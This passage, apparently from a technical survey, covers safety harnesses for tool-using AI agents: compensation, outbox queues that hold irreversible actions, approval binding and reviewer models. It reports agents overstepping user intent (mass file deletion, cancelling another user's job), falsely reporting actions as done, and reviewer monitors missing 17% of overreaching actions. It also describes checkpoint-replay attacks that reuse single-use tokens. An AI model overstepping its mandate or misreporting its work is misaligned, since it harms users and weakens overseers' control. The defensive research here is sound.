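*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a recovery layer that developers can add to existing agent frameworks without rewriting their agents. RAC logs every tool call. If a call fails, RAC retries it if the problem looks temporary, then looks for another tool that could do the same job. If neither works, it compensates for all completed calls in reverse order and adds a summary to the model's context. Developers can register a compensating tool in the framework's settings or in the tool's Model Context Protocol description. If they haven't, RAC asks a language model to find one.

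In customer service tests, RAC succeeded in 97% of airline tasks, 100% of retail tasks and 99% of telecom tasks, compared with 82%, 90% and 45% for an ordinary agent. SagaLLM did about as well as RAC, with 97%, 98% and 100%. An agent could also succeed by declining a task and leaving everything unchanged, so these figures don't measure how often compensation worked.

A harder test comes closer to measuring that. An agent had to book flights for three people, but the third booking always failed, so it had to cancel the first two. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, RAC succeeded in two of three runs, SagaLLM in one and the ordinary agent in none. With the stronger GPT-5.4, all three systems failed in every run. Three runs are too few to rank the systems, and SagaLLM's published code didn't work until Perera and colleagues modified it. But the results suggest that a stronger model doesn't remove the need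 for registered, tested compensations.

If RAC can't find a compensation for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. Perera and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification, but defend it with the example of a print command, which has no "unprint" command. If RAC raised an error for every such tool, it would block a lot of harmless work. They also argue that no compensation system can help with an action that has no compensation.

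The assumption is unsafe because irreversible tools are the most likely to lack a compensation. Suppose the booking agent sends the confirmation email and then fails to book a taxi. RAC cancels the hotel and the seat but treats the email as if it had no effect. The client still expects a visitor, and RAC's published procedure has no step that warns the model or the user about this.

Someone can instead register the print command once as having no effect that matters, and the harness can then run it freely. Calls to an unregistered tool should go to the gate by default. A recovery system can't take back a sent email, as Perera and colleagues point out, but a gate can hold the email before it is sent.

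Asking a language model to find a missing compensation is also risky, because a compensation is itself an action and can do damage. A model asked to undo "add a booking to this account" might propose "close this account". The harness should classify the proposed compensation like any other call, and shouldn't move the original action to the fast path until someone has tested the two together.

### Failed cancellations and lost replies

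Even a tested compensation can fail, for example because the hotel's website is down. RAC's published procedure stops the rollback at the first failed compensation and reports an error to the user. In the business trip, a failed hotel cancellation would leave the seat uncancelled while its refund window ran out. A better harness would continue with any compensation that doesn't depend on the failed one. It would also keep the failed one open in the log, retry it, and alert a person while there is still time to cancel by phone.

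Retrying is safe only if doing something twice has the same result as doing it once. Cancelling a booking a second time usually does nothing, but sending a refund a second time costs money. The harness can prevent this by attaching an *idempotency key*, a unique reference that lets the service recognise a repeated request and return the original result instead of acting again.

It can also be unclear whether the original call failed. *UndoBench* (2026), a benchmark with 36 fault scenarios, describes a payment that goes through but whose reply is lost, so the agent sees only a timeout. If the agent retries without an idempotency key, it may pay twice. If it assumes that the payment failed, it may not request a needed refund. Before the agent does either, the harness should use the reference in its log to check the payment's status with the payment service.

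### Checkpoints that repeat a payment

Restoring an agent's checkpoint can defeat this protection. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that sends $500 to Bob with a reference number it has generated itself. A later step crashes, and the framework restores the agent to a checkpoint from before the payment. The agent then pays again, but with a different reference number, because a language model may not generate exactly the same text twice. The bank treats the request as new, and Bob receives $1,000 in total.

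The researchers tested this with Claude Code's checkpoint feature, the model Qwen3-32B and a simulated bank. The agent made a duplicate payment in all ten runs that restored a checkpoint and in none of the ten that didn't. If Bob controlled one of the services the agent used, he could cause the crash deliberately and repeat the attack to get more money.

Restoring a checkpoint can also bring back an approval that the agent has already used. In one scenario, a manager approves the deletion of one customer's data with a single-use token. After the deletion, a dishonest employee restores an earlier checkpoint and tells the agent to delete a different customer's data with the same token. The second deletion went through in both attempts when the server checked only that the token was genuine. When the server also kept a list of used tokens, it rejected every attempt.

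Zheng and colleagues found reports of repeated or leftover effects in all 12 agent frameworks they surveyed. They propose a layer called ACRFence, which would keep a log of irreversible effects outside the agent's checkpoint. After a restore, a language model would compare each new call with the log:

- If the call has the same meaning as a logged one, ACRFence returns the recorded result without running it again. A new reference number or timestamp doesn't count as a difference.
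- If the meaning has changed, for example because the payment has a different recipient, ACRFence blocks the call until someone explicitly starts a new branch of the task.
- If the call uses a spent credential, ACRFence tells the agent before it tries.

Zheng and colleagues had not yet built ACRFence, so nobody knows how well this works. The comparison can also be ambiguous. If the user wants to send Bob another $500 after a restore, ACRFence might return the old receipt and send nothing. A missed payment is usually easier to fix than a duplicate one, but the user needs to know about it.

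More simply, the harness can generate the idempotency key and store it outside the checkpoint. It can then reuse the key when the restored agent reaches the same step, and the bank will recognise the repeat. This works for tasks with fixed steps. If the agent takes a different route after the restore, there may be no matching step, and the harness then still needs to compare the calls.

*AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context together with the files and programs under the harness's control. It reads the results of steps before the checkpoint from its log instead of rerunning them. It can't restore a bank account, so the harness still has to handle any payment made after the checkpoint. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) sets out formal rules for resuming an agent, tests five frameworks against them and provides a repair for the component that saves checkpoints. Such work is still unusual.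 *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory between sessions, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works.

### Several agents working at once

STRATUS avoids conflicts by allowing only one agent to make changes at a time. This is safe but slow, since an agent may spend minutes thinking between two changes.

*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows what can go wrong without such a rule. One agent was replacing a faulty version of a program in every service that ran it, while another was making a test copy of one of those services. The first agent listed the services before the copy existed, and the second read the version number before the first had corrected it. Both agents reported success, but the test copy was still running the faulty version. Neither agent had overwritten the other's work, so a check for overwritten files would have found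 nothing.

CoAgent lets agents work at the same time but decides in advance whose changes should come first. If one agent changes something that another has already read, CoAgent notifies the second agent, which decides whether the change affects its plan and repairs only the affected steps. If two changes happen in the wrong order, CoAgent can undo them and reapply them in the right order because every tool registers an undo before making a change.

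On ten tasks designed to cause conflicts, CoAgent was 1.4 times as fast as running the agents one after another, with correctness within 5% of that baseline. Locking data while an agent used it was only 1.04 times as fast as the baseline, because agents often waited for each other. Restarting an agent after each conflict was slower than running them one at a time. Without any coordination, only 13% of runs passed.

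An undo can cause the same kind of conflict as any other change. Suppose one agent books a hotel, a second agent orders a taxi to it, and the harness then cancels the hotel booking. If the harness logs what each agent has read, it can notify the second agent, which can then cancel the taxi. CoAgent relies on the model to recognise that such a notice matters. In tests with the low-cost model DeepSeek V4 Flash, the notified agent misjudged this in 5% of trials.

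## Holding irreversible actions until they may be released

On the path for irreversible actions, the model's call doesn't reach the tool until the rest of the work is settled:

1. The harness intercepts the tool call and looks up its class.
2. If the call is irreversible, the harness stores it in a queue with its exact arguments and an idempotency key.
3. The harness returns "queued" to the model, which can then carry on with other steps.
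4. When the group of actions that the call belongs to commits, and the call meets the other conditions for release, the harness sends it and records the result.
5. If the group aborts, the harness deletes the stored call.

The principal can still withdraw permission while the call is in the queue. In *AID-Guard* (2026), a system for authorising agents' actions, withdrawing permission blocks a request the system has not yet submitted, but doesn't cancel one it has already submitted.

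### The transactional outbox

This queue comes from a standard solution to an older problem. Suppose a booking service has to save a booking in its database and send a message about it to another program. If it sends the message first, the database may then roll back, and the other program will have received a message about a booking that doesn't exist. If it saves the booking first, it may crash before sending the message.

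*Pattern: Transactional outbox* (Richardson, 2025) describes the solution. The service writes the message into a table in its database, the *outbox*, in the same transaction as the booking, so the database keeps both or neither. A separate program, the *relay*, sends the messages in the outbox. The relay can find them by reading the database's log of changes or by checking the table at intervals, which works with any SQL database according to Richardson's *Pattern: Polling publisher*.

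If the relay crashes after sending a message but before recording that it did, it sends the message again when it restarts. Receivers therefore have to recognise repeats, for example by keeping a list of message numbers. A program can do this easily, but a human client will see both copies of a repeated email.

For emails, the harness therefore has to choose between risking a duplicate and risking a loss. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent system with an outbox that risks a loss rather than a duplicate. After a crash, unsent calls stay in the queue. The system resends a call it had already dispatched only if there is evidence that the first attempt didn't complete. Otherwise it records the information it has about the call so that someone can investigate.

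Because an agent chooses its calls during the task, the harness also has to work out which calls belong together and when the group is complete.

### How Atomix runs each class of action

Atomix, the system by Mohammadi and colleagues, addresses both questions. Each tool has an *adapter*, a short piece of code that gives the class of a call and the resources it reads or changes, such as a file or a booking. Atomix then runs the call in one of three ways:

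| Class in Atomix | Examples | When the agent makes the call | On commit | On abort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible, with or without a cost | Database writes, refundable bookings | The tool runs and returns its real result | The effect stands | Atomix runs the compensating action |
| Bufferable | Local file writes, data in memory | Atomix stores the change and returns "staged" | Atomix applies the change | Atomix discards the change |
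| Irreversible | Emails, bank transfers | Atomix holds the call and returns "queued" | Atomix runs the tool | Atomix deletes the call |

Compensable actions, such as the hotel booking, belong in the first row, so outsiders can see them before the commit. Staged changes and held calls stay hidden from outsiders until the commit.

### Sealing and the commit rule

Atomix groups related calls into a transaction. The *orchestrator*, the part of the harness that coordinates the agents, decides how much work one transaction covers. A transaction is usually one phase of a task, such as arranging a single trip.

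Once every call in the transaction has returned or been cancelled, the orchestrator *seals* the transaction. Sealing freezes its *footprint*, the list of everything it has read or may change. If a late call would add to the footprint, Atomix aborts the transaction. Without sealing, the harness might send a confirmation that includes a booking later found to have failed.

A sealed transaction may still have to wait for other agents. Atomix gives each transaction's reads and effects a timestamp, which is just a number that increases over time. Each resource *r* also has a progress marker, frontier(*r*). The orchestrator may move this marker up to *e* only after every transaction that touches *r* and has a timestamp below *e* has finished. A sealed transaction *T* can commit only if

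frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every r in R(T)

Here R(T) is the set of resources in the footprint and e(T) is the latest timestamp in it.

For example, suppose one agent is changing a traveller's hotel in a transaction with timestamp 7. A second agent reads the old hotel's address and queues a confirmation email with timestamp 9. The email has to wait until the booking's marker reaches 9, which can't happen while the change at 7 is unfinished. When that change commits, Atomix detects that the booking is no longer the version the second agent read. It aborts the second transaction, deletes the queued email and schedules a retry.

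The version check matters as much as the waiting. When four agents worked on the same retail order in a test, Atomix committed no conflicting changes in 100 runs. Without the version check, it committed nearly five per run. Locking the order for the whole workflow also prevented conflicts but made agents wait 112 milliseconds on average, while Atomix added no wait.

The commit rule relies on the orchestrator to move the markers correctly. When the experimenters made it move them too early, all 200 test transactions committed out of order, and when it never moved them, all 200 waited. An agent that hangs can block others that need the same resource until the orchestrator stops waiting for it.

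### A trip that commits and a trip that aborts

In Mohammadi and colleagues' example, an agent reserves a hotel, a flight and a rental car, then emails a confirmation. The three reservations run immediately and return real confirmation numbers, which the agent can put in the email. But Atomix holds the email and returns "queued". When all the calls have returned, the orchestrator seals the transaction. Once the markers allow it, Atomix accepts the reservations as final, sends the email and reports that the transaction has committed.

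Suppose instead that the agent requests the car and queues the email at the same time, and the rental company rejects the request. Atomix deletes the queued email, then cancels the flight and then the hotel. If the hotel keeps a fee, Atomix labels the outcome "unresolved" and reports it to the operator. Nobody receives an email about a car the traveller doesn't have, whereas a harness that relied on compensation alone would have sent the email as soon as the agent asked.

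### The test with 500 invalid emails

To test the gate, the experimenters connected Atomix and several other methods to a real destination for emails and web messages that kept everything it received. They created five situations in which a transaction should abort:

- a tool fails
- the harness picks a different plan from several that agents are trying in parallel
- the agent has read data that is now out of date
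- a final check rejects the transaction
- a call times out

Each method faced each situation 100 times, so it had 500 chances to send an email that it should have held back.

| Method | Invalid emails sent, out of 500 | Situations in which they went out |
|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 0 | None |
| Try-Confirm-Cancel | 0 | None |
| Locks, a log and rollback | 0 | None |
| Checkpoint replay | 200 | Tool failure, timeout |
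| Atomix with email in the wrong class | 300 | Rejected plan, outdated data, timeout |
| Compensation alone | 400 | All except a failed final check |
| No transaction | 500 | All |

Every method also delivered all 500 valid emails, so Atomix didn't reach zero by blocking everything. Checkpoint replay failed because it repeated calls after a fault.

In each situation, each method sent either all 100 invalid emails or none, so the test is closer to five checks of the design than to 500 independent trials. The paper's 95% confidence upper bound on the true leak rate, 0.74%, applies only to these five situations and can't be used to predict the rate in others.

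Two older methods did as well as Atomix but needed more code for each tool. *Try-Confirm-Cancel* requires each tool to have a tentative version of its action, a confirmation and a cancellation, which together took about 50 lines. The lock-based method took about 30 lines per tool, including a rule for when to hold the tool's effects, and an Atomix adapter took about 17.

However, Atomix has more shared code. Its transaction manager is about 500 lines, compared with 115 for Try-Confirm-Cancel and 168 for the locking method. By these counts, Atomix needs less code in total than Try-Confirm-Cancel once there are 12 tools, and less than the locking method once there are 26. The prototype has 20 adapters, so the locking method would have needed slightly less code. A team that installs an existing version of Atomix doesn't have to write the shared code, so the amount of code needed for each tool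 matters more.

### Wrong labels and bad decisions

The 300 emails that leaked from the misconfigured version show how much depends on the class. If the adapter labels email as reversible, Atomix sends it immediately and the gate never gets involved. A separate test introduced one kind of error at a time into the adapters, with 200 trials for each:

| Error in the adapter | Result in 200 trials |
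|---|---|
| Wrong class | 17 irreversible actions leaked |
| Missing compensating action | 35 irreversible actions leaked, with an alert |
| Too few resources listed | 66 conflicts between transactions |
| Too many resources listed | No leaks or conflicts, but less work can run in parallel |

Misclassifying actions produced a leak rate of 8.5% here, compared with 60% in the email test. A misclassified action counts as a leak only if its transaction later aborts, and all 500 transactions in the email test were supposed to abort. The rate in a real deployment would depend on how often transactions abort.

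Even a correctly labeled action can be a bad idea. In another test, agents attempted 22 transactions with invalid content, and Atomix committed all of them. With a content check added just before the commit, it committed none.

Holding the calls lets such a check cover the whole task. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, an agent summarises a log that contains a secret key and prepares a message to co-workers. Cordon records in its queue that the message draws on the log. In tests on 45 workflows, Cordon stopped the harmful effect before the commit in all of them, while adaptations of existing defences did so in 14. The researchers built these workflows around risks that span several steps, so the comparison favours a system that checks all the steps.

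Atomix is less impressive as a general recovery system. In customer service tasks where 30% of tool calls failed, GPT-4.1 completed 17 of 30 tasks cleanly with Atomix and 16 with checkpoint replay. None of the other methods completed more than two cleanly. Atomix's main advantage over checkpoint replay is that it doesn't send the wrong emails. It adds only about 8 microseconds per step.

The prototype runs in a single process and has only basic protection against crashes. In tests that stopped it at four points around an effect, 50 times at each point, no effect ran twice. But in the 100 trials where the crash came before the effect, the effect never ran. An agent could therefore receive "queued" for a held email that is never sent.

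### When the agent needs the real answer

Returning "queued" doesn't help an agent that needs a real result before it can continue, such as the number of a non-refundable ticket.

Models can often work for a while with a placeholder instead of a call's result. In *Concurrency without Model Changes*, Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026) gave models a placeholder for each unfinished call, which the models used as an argument in further calls. To get the actual result, a model called a function that waited for it. This method made a coding agent 1.4 times as fast with no loss of accuracy.

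In that system the tools were already running or about to run, so the wait ended when they finished. With a gate, the wait might never end. The gate holds the ticket purchase until the orchestrator seals the transaction. The orchestrator can't seal it until the agent has made its remaining calls, and the agent needs the ticket number to make them.

The harness can avoid this by ending the transaction at the purchase. The agent first does everything that doesn't require the ticket number. The harness then commits, buys the ticket and starts a new transaction with the real number. If the new transaction fails, the traveller still owns the ticket, so the agent should do as much as possible before the purchase.

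When a person has to approve the call, the delay may last hours. In *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), a design for business software, the agent receives an identifier for the pending request and an estimate of the wait, and can work on other tasks in the meantime. The system saves the complete call and notifies the agent after the decision. If the person approves, the system runs the saved call with the same arguments the person saw.

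A model may also mistake "queued" for "sent" and tell the traveller that the client has the details. *HINTBench* (2026), a benchmark of mistakes that agents make without being attacked, includes false reports of this kind, such as describing a draft order as submitted.

Even an accepted call may not have the intended effect. Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski (2026), in *When the Consumer Is an Agent*, asked agents to copy a file to another storage site within 30 seconds. In 23 of 56 runs with no deliberately introduced fault, the file wasn't fully there by the deadline. Some models had given the site's display name instead of the internal identifier the service needed, and the service accepted the call but copied nothing. In a second version of the experiment, a separate program checked the storage site and let the agent report success only after the program had found the file.

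A harness can use its queue in a similar way. At the end of a task, it can show the user its own record of sent, held and cancelled actions alongside the model's summary.

### Two irreversible actions at different services

Suppose an agent has to pay a non-refundable deposit to a venue and email the invitations. The harness can hold both until everything else is ready, but it can't guarantee that both will then succeed. If it pays the deposit and the mail server rejects the invitations, the result is a *partial commit*, a transaction that is only half done.

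Databases can avoid this with *two-phase commit*, in which a coordinator signals all participants to go ahead only after each one guarantees that it can complete its part. Email servers and most web services can't give this guarantee, and Mohammadi and colleagues point out that software on the agent's side can't make up for that. *Beyond Memory* (2026), which proposes a way to store the state of long-lived agents, comes to the same conclusion. According to *When AI Agents Commit* (2026), an outbox and receivers that recognise repeats handle storage and duplicates, but don't guarantee that each of several different services acts exactly once.

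Atomix releases such actions one after another. If one keeps failing, Atomix stops after a limited number of retries and records which actions went out and which didn't, so that a person can decide what to do.

The order of release can make a partial commit less likely. Suppose the payment fails permanently in 5% of cases and the email in 1%, independently. The job ends up half done in about 1% of cases if the harness pays first (0.95 × 0.01), and in about 5% if it emails first (0.99 × 0.05). The harness should therefore usually start with the action that is more likely to fail. The order should also depend on which partial commit would do more harm. A host who has paid can send the invitations later by other means, but guests who already have an invitation may turn up at a venue that nobody has booked.

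### Why irreversible calls must not run early

Agents spend much of their time waiting for models and tools. *Speculative execution* reduces the wait by guessing a call and running it before the model has confirmed it, so the result is ready early if the guess is right. If the guess is wrong, the harness throws the result away, which is enough for a flight search but not for an email that has already been sent.

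SpecMem (Song, Zhao and colleagues, *SPECMEM*, 2026) bases its guesses on each user's earlier calls. Someone who emailed Anna yesterday may want to send a similar email today, so yesterday's call is a good starting point. But if today's email is for Ben, running the guessed call sends it to Anna instead.

The researchers simulated streams of 400 calls to 21 tools, 14 of which had irreversible effects. They compared three rules for running guesses early:

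| Rule | Wrong irreversible actions per stream | Harmless early runs per stream |
|---|---|---|
| Run every guess | 124 | 255 |
| Run an irreversible guess only if it closely matches a past request | 40 | 244 |
| Never run an irreversible guess early | 0 | 214 |

The zero in the last row follows from the rule, as Song and colleagues acknowledge. The simulation is more useful for showing how often the rule delays correct calls. About 41 correct irreversible calls per stream had to wait for confirmation. About three quarters of the irreversible guesses were wrong, which may be a much higher error rate than in real use.

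Better guesses would reduce the harm, but a confidence threshold can't reliably separate right guesses from wrong ones. With real model outputs, some wrong guesses had a similarity score of 0.9995 out of 1, and a threshold of 0.9 still let through 33% to 60% of wrong guesses. This is expected, because a request to email Ben can look almost identical to a request to email Anna.

Fareed (2026), in *Cost-Aware Speculative Execution for LLM-Agent Workflows*, bars irreversible calls from speculation for a different reason. His method runs a step early if the expected value is high enough:

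EV = P × L − (1 − P) × C

P is the chance that the guess is useful, L is the value of the time saved, and C is the cost of the model's wasted work. This formula has no term for the damage done by a wrong email, so Fareed doesn't apply it to calls that could cause such damage.

The bar makes sense once C includes the damage. In one of Fareed's examples, a correct guess saves five seconds, worth $0.05, and a wrong one wastes $0.0165. Even if the guess were right 99% of the time, running the action early would lose money on average once a mistake caused more than about $4.93 of damage. Sending a confidential email to the wrong person could easily cost far more.

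Fareed allows a guessed call to run early in three cases: it has no side effects, the corrected call would overwrite its effect, or the harness can hold its effect back until it has checked the guess. The second case does not apply if the wrong guess changes Anna's record and the corrected call changes Ben's, because the change to Anna's record remains. Song and colleagues make the related point that idempotent calls can still do harm. Deleting a file twice has the same result as deleting it once, but the file may be the wrong one.

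Compensable calls fall in between. SpecMem's rule lets them run early, but a wrong guess about a hotel could cost the traveller a cancellation fee, so the harness should include that fee in C. Even read-only calls can reveal private information, and *Ghost Tool Calls* (2026) raises this problem for calls the agent later abandons. An early search for hotels near a cancer clinic reveals something about the traveller to the booking site, even if the agent never needed the search.

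The harness can still save time on irreversible calls by preparing them early. In *Speculative Interaction Agents* (2026), the model reasons about and chooses a call while the user is still giving information, but the system waits for a final confirmation before running any tool that changes something. Atomix lets agents try several plans in parallel and keeps each plan's emails in the queue until the harness has picked a plan. In tests with up to 16 plans, no email from a rejected plan went out.

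## What must be checked before an irreversible action is released

An irreversible call is easier to judge at the gate than when the model first makes it, because the rest of the task is settled by then and the harness can compare the call with everything the agent has read and done. For the confirmation email, the harness can check the recipients, whether the bookings are still valid, and where each part of the text came from.

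### Six checks

| Check | What the harness compares | A mistake it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Exact arguments and target | The call and the real object it would affect | The agent picks another person's file because the name is similar |
| Current authority | The action and the permissions that hold now | The agent uses a credential meant for another purpose |
| Freshness | The facts behind the call and their source | The email confirms a hotel that another agent has since cancelled |
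| Origin of the data | The contents of the call and where they came from | A message to co-workers includes a password from a log |
| Fit with the request | The action and what the user asked for | The user wants old drafts tidied, and the agent deletes them |
| Total amount or scope | This call plus earlier ones, and a limit | The agent makes ten payments, each just under the limit |

Different incidents call for different checks. At PocketOS, an authority check would have stopped the deletion, because Crane had created the token only to manage custom domains. In the Claude Code incident, the agent had permission to delete the old mirror and the user wanted it gone, so a scope limit would have been more useful. The mirror held 7,332 files, but the script deleted 55,550. A harness that first counted the files, following the same junctions as the script, could have paused for confirmation.

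To check the target, the harness has to find out what a name or number in the call refers to. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched a computing cluster, chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The call was valid, but the job could have belonged to someone else. A harness can look up the job's owner before it releases such a call.

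Limits on totals matter because an agent can split one large action into several small ones. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) describes a gateway that by default requires a new approval once a user's agents have made five changes or spent $200 within ten minutes.

### Binding an approval to one call

Suppose the traveller approves the email to the client, and the harness records only that "the email" is approved. If the agent then changes the address or adds a recipient, the changed email goes out under the old approval. European payment rules deal with the same problem. Kodathala and colleagues explain that the code a customer enters for an online payment is valid only for the amount and payee the customer was shown.

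A harness can bind an approval in a similar way:

1. It writes the call in a standard form that includes every argument and the full path of every file.
2. It computes a hash of that form.
3. It shows the approver a summary built from the call itself.
4. It records an approval that covers only this hash, works once and expires at a set time.
5. It releases the stored call. If the agent submits different arguments, the hash no longer matches and the harness refuses.

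Many tools for building agents don't do this by default. Kodathala and colleagues tested eight approval mechanisms. Four let someone change the arguments after approval, three prevented it, and one prevented it only partly. In five of the eight, restoring an earlier state let a call run twice on the same approval, as happened with the single-use deletion token described earlier.

The matching hash shows that the call is the one that was approved, but the circumstances may have changed since then. If the traveller approves the email at nine and the client cancels the meeting at noon, the hash still matches at three. The harness should check authority, freshness and totals again immediately before release, and ask for a new approval if something relevant has changed. A change in the short gap between this check and the action will still be missed unless the receiving service can refuse a call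 whose conditions no longer hold.

The summary shown to the approver also affects the decision. Kodathala and colleagues asked 15 language models to approve or refuse requests, some of which differed from what the user wanted. The models refused 30% of those requests when they saw only the agent's description, and 98% when they saw a summary built from the actual call. In one case, the agent described an email correctly but left out an extra recipient. All 15 models approved the email based on that description, and all refused it when the summary listed both recipients.

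The models also refused 16% of harmless requests when they had the full summary, mostly because the test messages contained placeholder text. Without those refusals, the rate would have been 2%. No people took part, so the experiment doesn't show how carefully a person would read the summary.

### When a check pays for itself

An earlier calculation dealt with how sure the harness must be that an action is irreversible before it prompts anyone. Even when the class is certain, a check is worthwhile only if it prevents more loss than it costs. Let *q* be the chance that the call is a mistake, *d* the share of mistakes the check detects, *L* the loss from a mistake and *c* the cost of the check. The check pays for itself if

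q × d × L > c

Suppose that one call in 500 is a mistake and a review detects 90% of mistakes. If a mistake costs $50,000, reviewing a call saves 0.002 × 0.9 × $50,000 = $90 on average, so a $5 review is well worth it. If someone can undo the mistake for $20, the same review saves less than 4 cents. The review breaks even when a mistake costs about $2,800.

Separate paths for reversible and irreversible actions save money. Reviewing every call at $5 would waste nearly all of that money on reversible actions, but skipping review altogether would mean an expected loss of $100 on each $50,000 call. Reversible calls may still deserve automatic checks that cost a fraction of a cent.

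The $20 figure assumes that somebody notices the mistake in time. If 1% of mistakes on the fast path go unnoticed until the undo has expired, and each of those costs $50,000, the average loss per mistake rises from $20 to about $520. The review would then save about 94 cents, still well below its cost, and most of that saving would come from the few mistakes noticed too late. Longer undo windows may therefore be a better investment than more reviews.

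False alarms reduce the benefit of review. If the review wrongly holds 16% of good calls and each delay costs $20, false alarms cost about $3 per call on average. This hardly matters when the review saves $90, but it makes reviewing reversible calls even less worthwhile.

### Cordon's check of the whole task

Cordon, the outbox system by Chen and colleagues, treats a whole task as one transaction, which is how it can catch a message that draws on a log with a secret key. It has four main parts:

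- The *shadow state* is a private copy of the files. The agent's changes take effect there, so the agent can work with them, but the real files stay as they are until commit.
- The *effect outbox* holds messages, web requests and other actions that reach the outside world.
- The *lineage graph* records which results the agent used to produce later ones. If the agent summarises a log and puts the summary in a message, the graph contains a path from the log to the message.
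- The *authority record* lists what the agent may do. Each human approval covers one action, one destination and one period of time.

Cordon's commit condition combines these parts:

commit(T) ⇒ valid(T, Cₜ) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W, D)

Cordon may commit a transaction only if the transaction is valid under the current constraints, all its outside effects are still waiting to be released, and Cordon can still undo all its local writes and deletions. The constraints are the user's intent, the agent's authority and the system's policy at that moment. A transaction that was valid when the agent planned it can therefore fail at commit if the user has since changed the instructions.

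The lineage graph lets Cordon enforce rules that a search of the outgoing text could not. For example, no path may lead from a secret to an unauthorised destination, even if the agent has reworded the secret. Untrusted text also can't justify a change to a sensitive file unless the transaction passes validation.

The shadow state shows what a command does before the change takes effect. In one test, a routine-looking helper command also changed the computer's remote login settings. In another, a cleanup command stayed inside the permitted folder but deleted more files than the policy allowed. Cordon blocked both commands before commit.

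Cordon stopped all 45 harmful effects in a test that combined nine types of existing defence with five types of risk. The adapted defences stopped 14, detected five too late and missed 26. Chen and colleagues chose the workflows themselves, so the result doesn't predict how often Cordon would catch unfamiliar risks.

Cordon's undo took a median of 4.17 milliseconds, and the agent could continue its task after all 15 rollbacks. Restoring files with a basic Git command left a median of 73 differences, and the agent couldn't continue in any of the 15 trials. A more thorough Git cleanup worked in 12 of the 15 trials, but it didn't restore changed file permissions.

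Cordon had little effect on success in ordinary tasks. On a subset of τ-bench, the customer service benchmark, success was 87.5% without Cordon and 90.0% with it. On a subset of Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a command line, it was 100% both times. In the 45 risky workflows, the average time, including the wait for approval, rose from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds when every request was approved. A busy manager would probably take much longer to answer.

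Cordon can check only the effects it can observe. If a tool can't report what it changes, Cordon either blocks the tool or records that it has gone outside the protected area. The lineage graph also has to contain the right links, which can be hard to guarantee when a language model paraphrases information.

### Acting on unconfirmed facts

A call may match the user's request but rely on information that turns out to be wrong. *MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a support agent that looks up order 841 and notes that it qualifies for a refund. If agents share a memory, another agent can read the note and pay the refund before anyone discovers that the lookup was wrong.

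MemTX keeps each new note *tentative* until it has passed four checks:

1. **Evidence.** The agent that wrote the note must have a confidence of at least 0.6, unless the information came from a source with an authority score of at least 0.9, such as the user.
2. **Validity.** The period for which the note holds must include the present.
3. **Conflict.** The note must not contradict a newer note or one from a more authoritative source. If two equally authoritative sources disagree, MemTX sets the new note aside for the user to review.
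4. **Dependency.** None of the notes behind it may be awaiting withdrawal.

MemTX blocks irreversible calls while a newly written note is still tentative, even if the agent making the call wrote it. The support agent must confirm or discard its note about order 841 before it can pay the refund. If someone later withdraws a confirmed note, MemTX also withdraws the beliefs derived from it and flags any refund already paid as an effect it can't reverse.

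Li and colleagues tested MemTX on 60 cases designed to mislead an agent and 30 in which the agent should go ahead. MemTX had the highest success rate with four of the five models, from 81% to 96%. With GPT-5.5, the strongest of the five, it succeeded in 76% of cases, compared with 78% for an extended version of Cordon. In a separate test of 24 refund tasks, MemTX was the only one of nine methods that never led to a harmful refund with any model.

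This protection is limited. MemTX has a stricter rule for transactions that act on the outside world, which also requires at least one note at the highest level, "action-safe". The main experiments with language models didn't use this rule, and even under it, the action-safe note could concern something other than the refund. In scripted tests, removing the evidence check made no difference to safety, so an agent's stated confidence may add little.

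All nine methods failed every case in one group of harder tests. In these cases, the agent copied private information into a shared summary without recording where it came from, and then acted on the summary. Without that record, a lineage check can't trace the information to its source. A harness could avoid this failure by assuming that each message depends on everything in the agent's context, but it would then hold many harmless messages.

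### Rules, models and people

| Who decides | Works best for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed rule | Recipients, permissions, expiry times and totals | It can't work out what the user meant |
| A second model | Fit with the request and unusual content | It sometimes misjudges, and an attacker may mislead it |
| A person | Intentions and facts that no computer holds | Review is slow and expensive, and people stop reading |

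Fixed rules should come first because they are cheap and give the same answer every time, however convincing the agent's explanation is.

Asking the agent's own model whether an action is safe is not enough, because the model may carry out an action it has said to stop. *SEAM* (2026) tested this with agents that operate programs through the screen. When asked about a harmful step, models that reasoned first answered "stop" on 90% to 97% of harmful tasks. When performing the tasks themselves, they still carried out 18% to 51% of the harms, and they had said to stop 81% to 89% of the harms they carried out.

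A harness that ran this check separately and enforced the result could have prevented most of these. It would also have held 9% to 15% of the harmless tasks used for comparison. The check must be given the relevant facts, because agents in the experiment often failed to use information they had read a few screens earlier.

Anthropic uses a separate model to review actions in Claude Code's *auto mode*. Reading files and editing files inside the project need no review, while most shell commands and web requests do. The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. The agent therefore can't use its explanations to persuade the reviewer to approve an action, and hostile text on a web page doesn't reach the reviewer directly.

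This is a reasonable compromise on the problem Fokou had with Parallax, whose reviewer blocked legitimate commands because it had no information about the task. Anthropic had the same problem when its reviewer received only the tool calls. That version missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions the user had plainly requested.

The reviewer works in two stages. A quick check, told to block when in doubt, flags 8.5% of ordinary calls. The model then reasons about the flagged calls in more detail, which reduces false alarms to 0.4% of 10,000 calls by Anthropic's employees. But the full process missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. The sample is small, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

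In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. A user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed change to a shared project) hasn't necessarily agreed to overwrite the project's history. The harness could require the user to approve each irreversible action explicitly, so the reviewer doesn't have to infer consent from a vague request.

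### How carefully people read approval prompts

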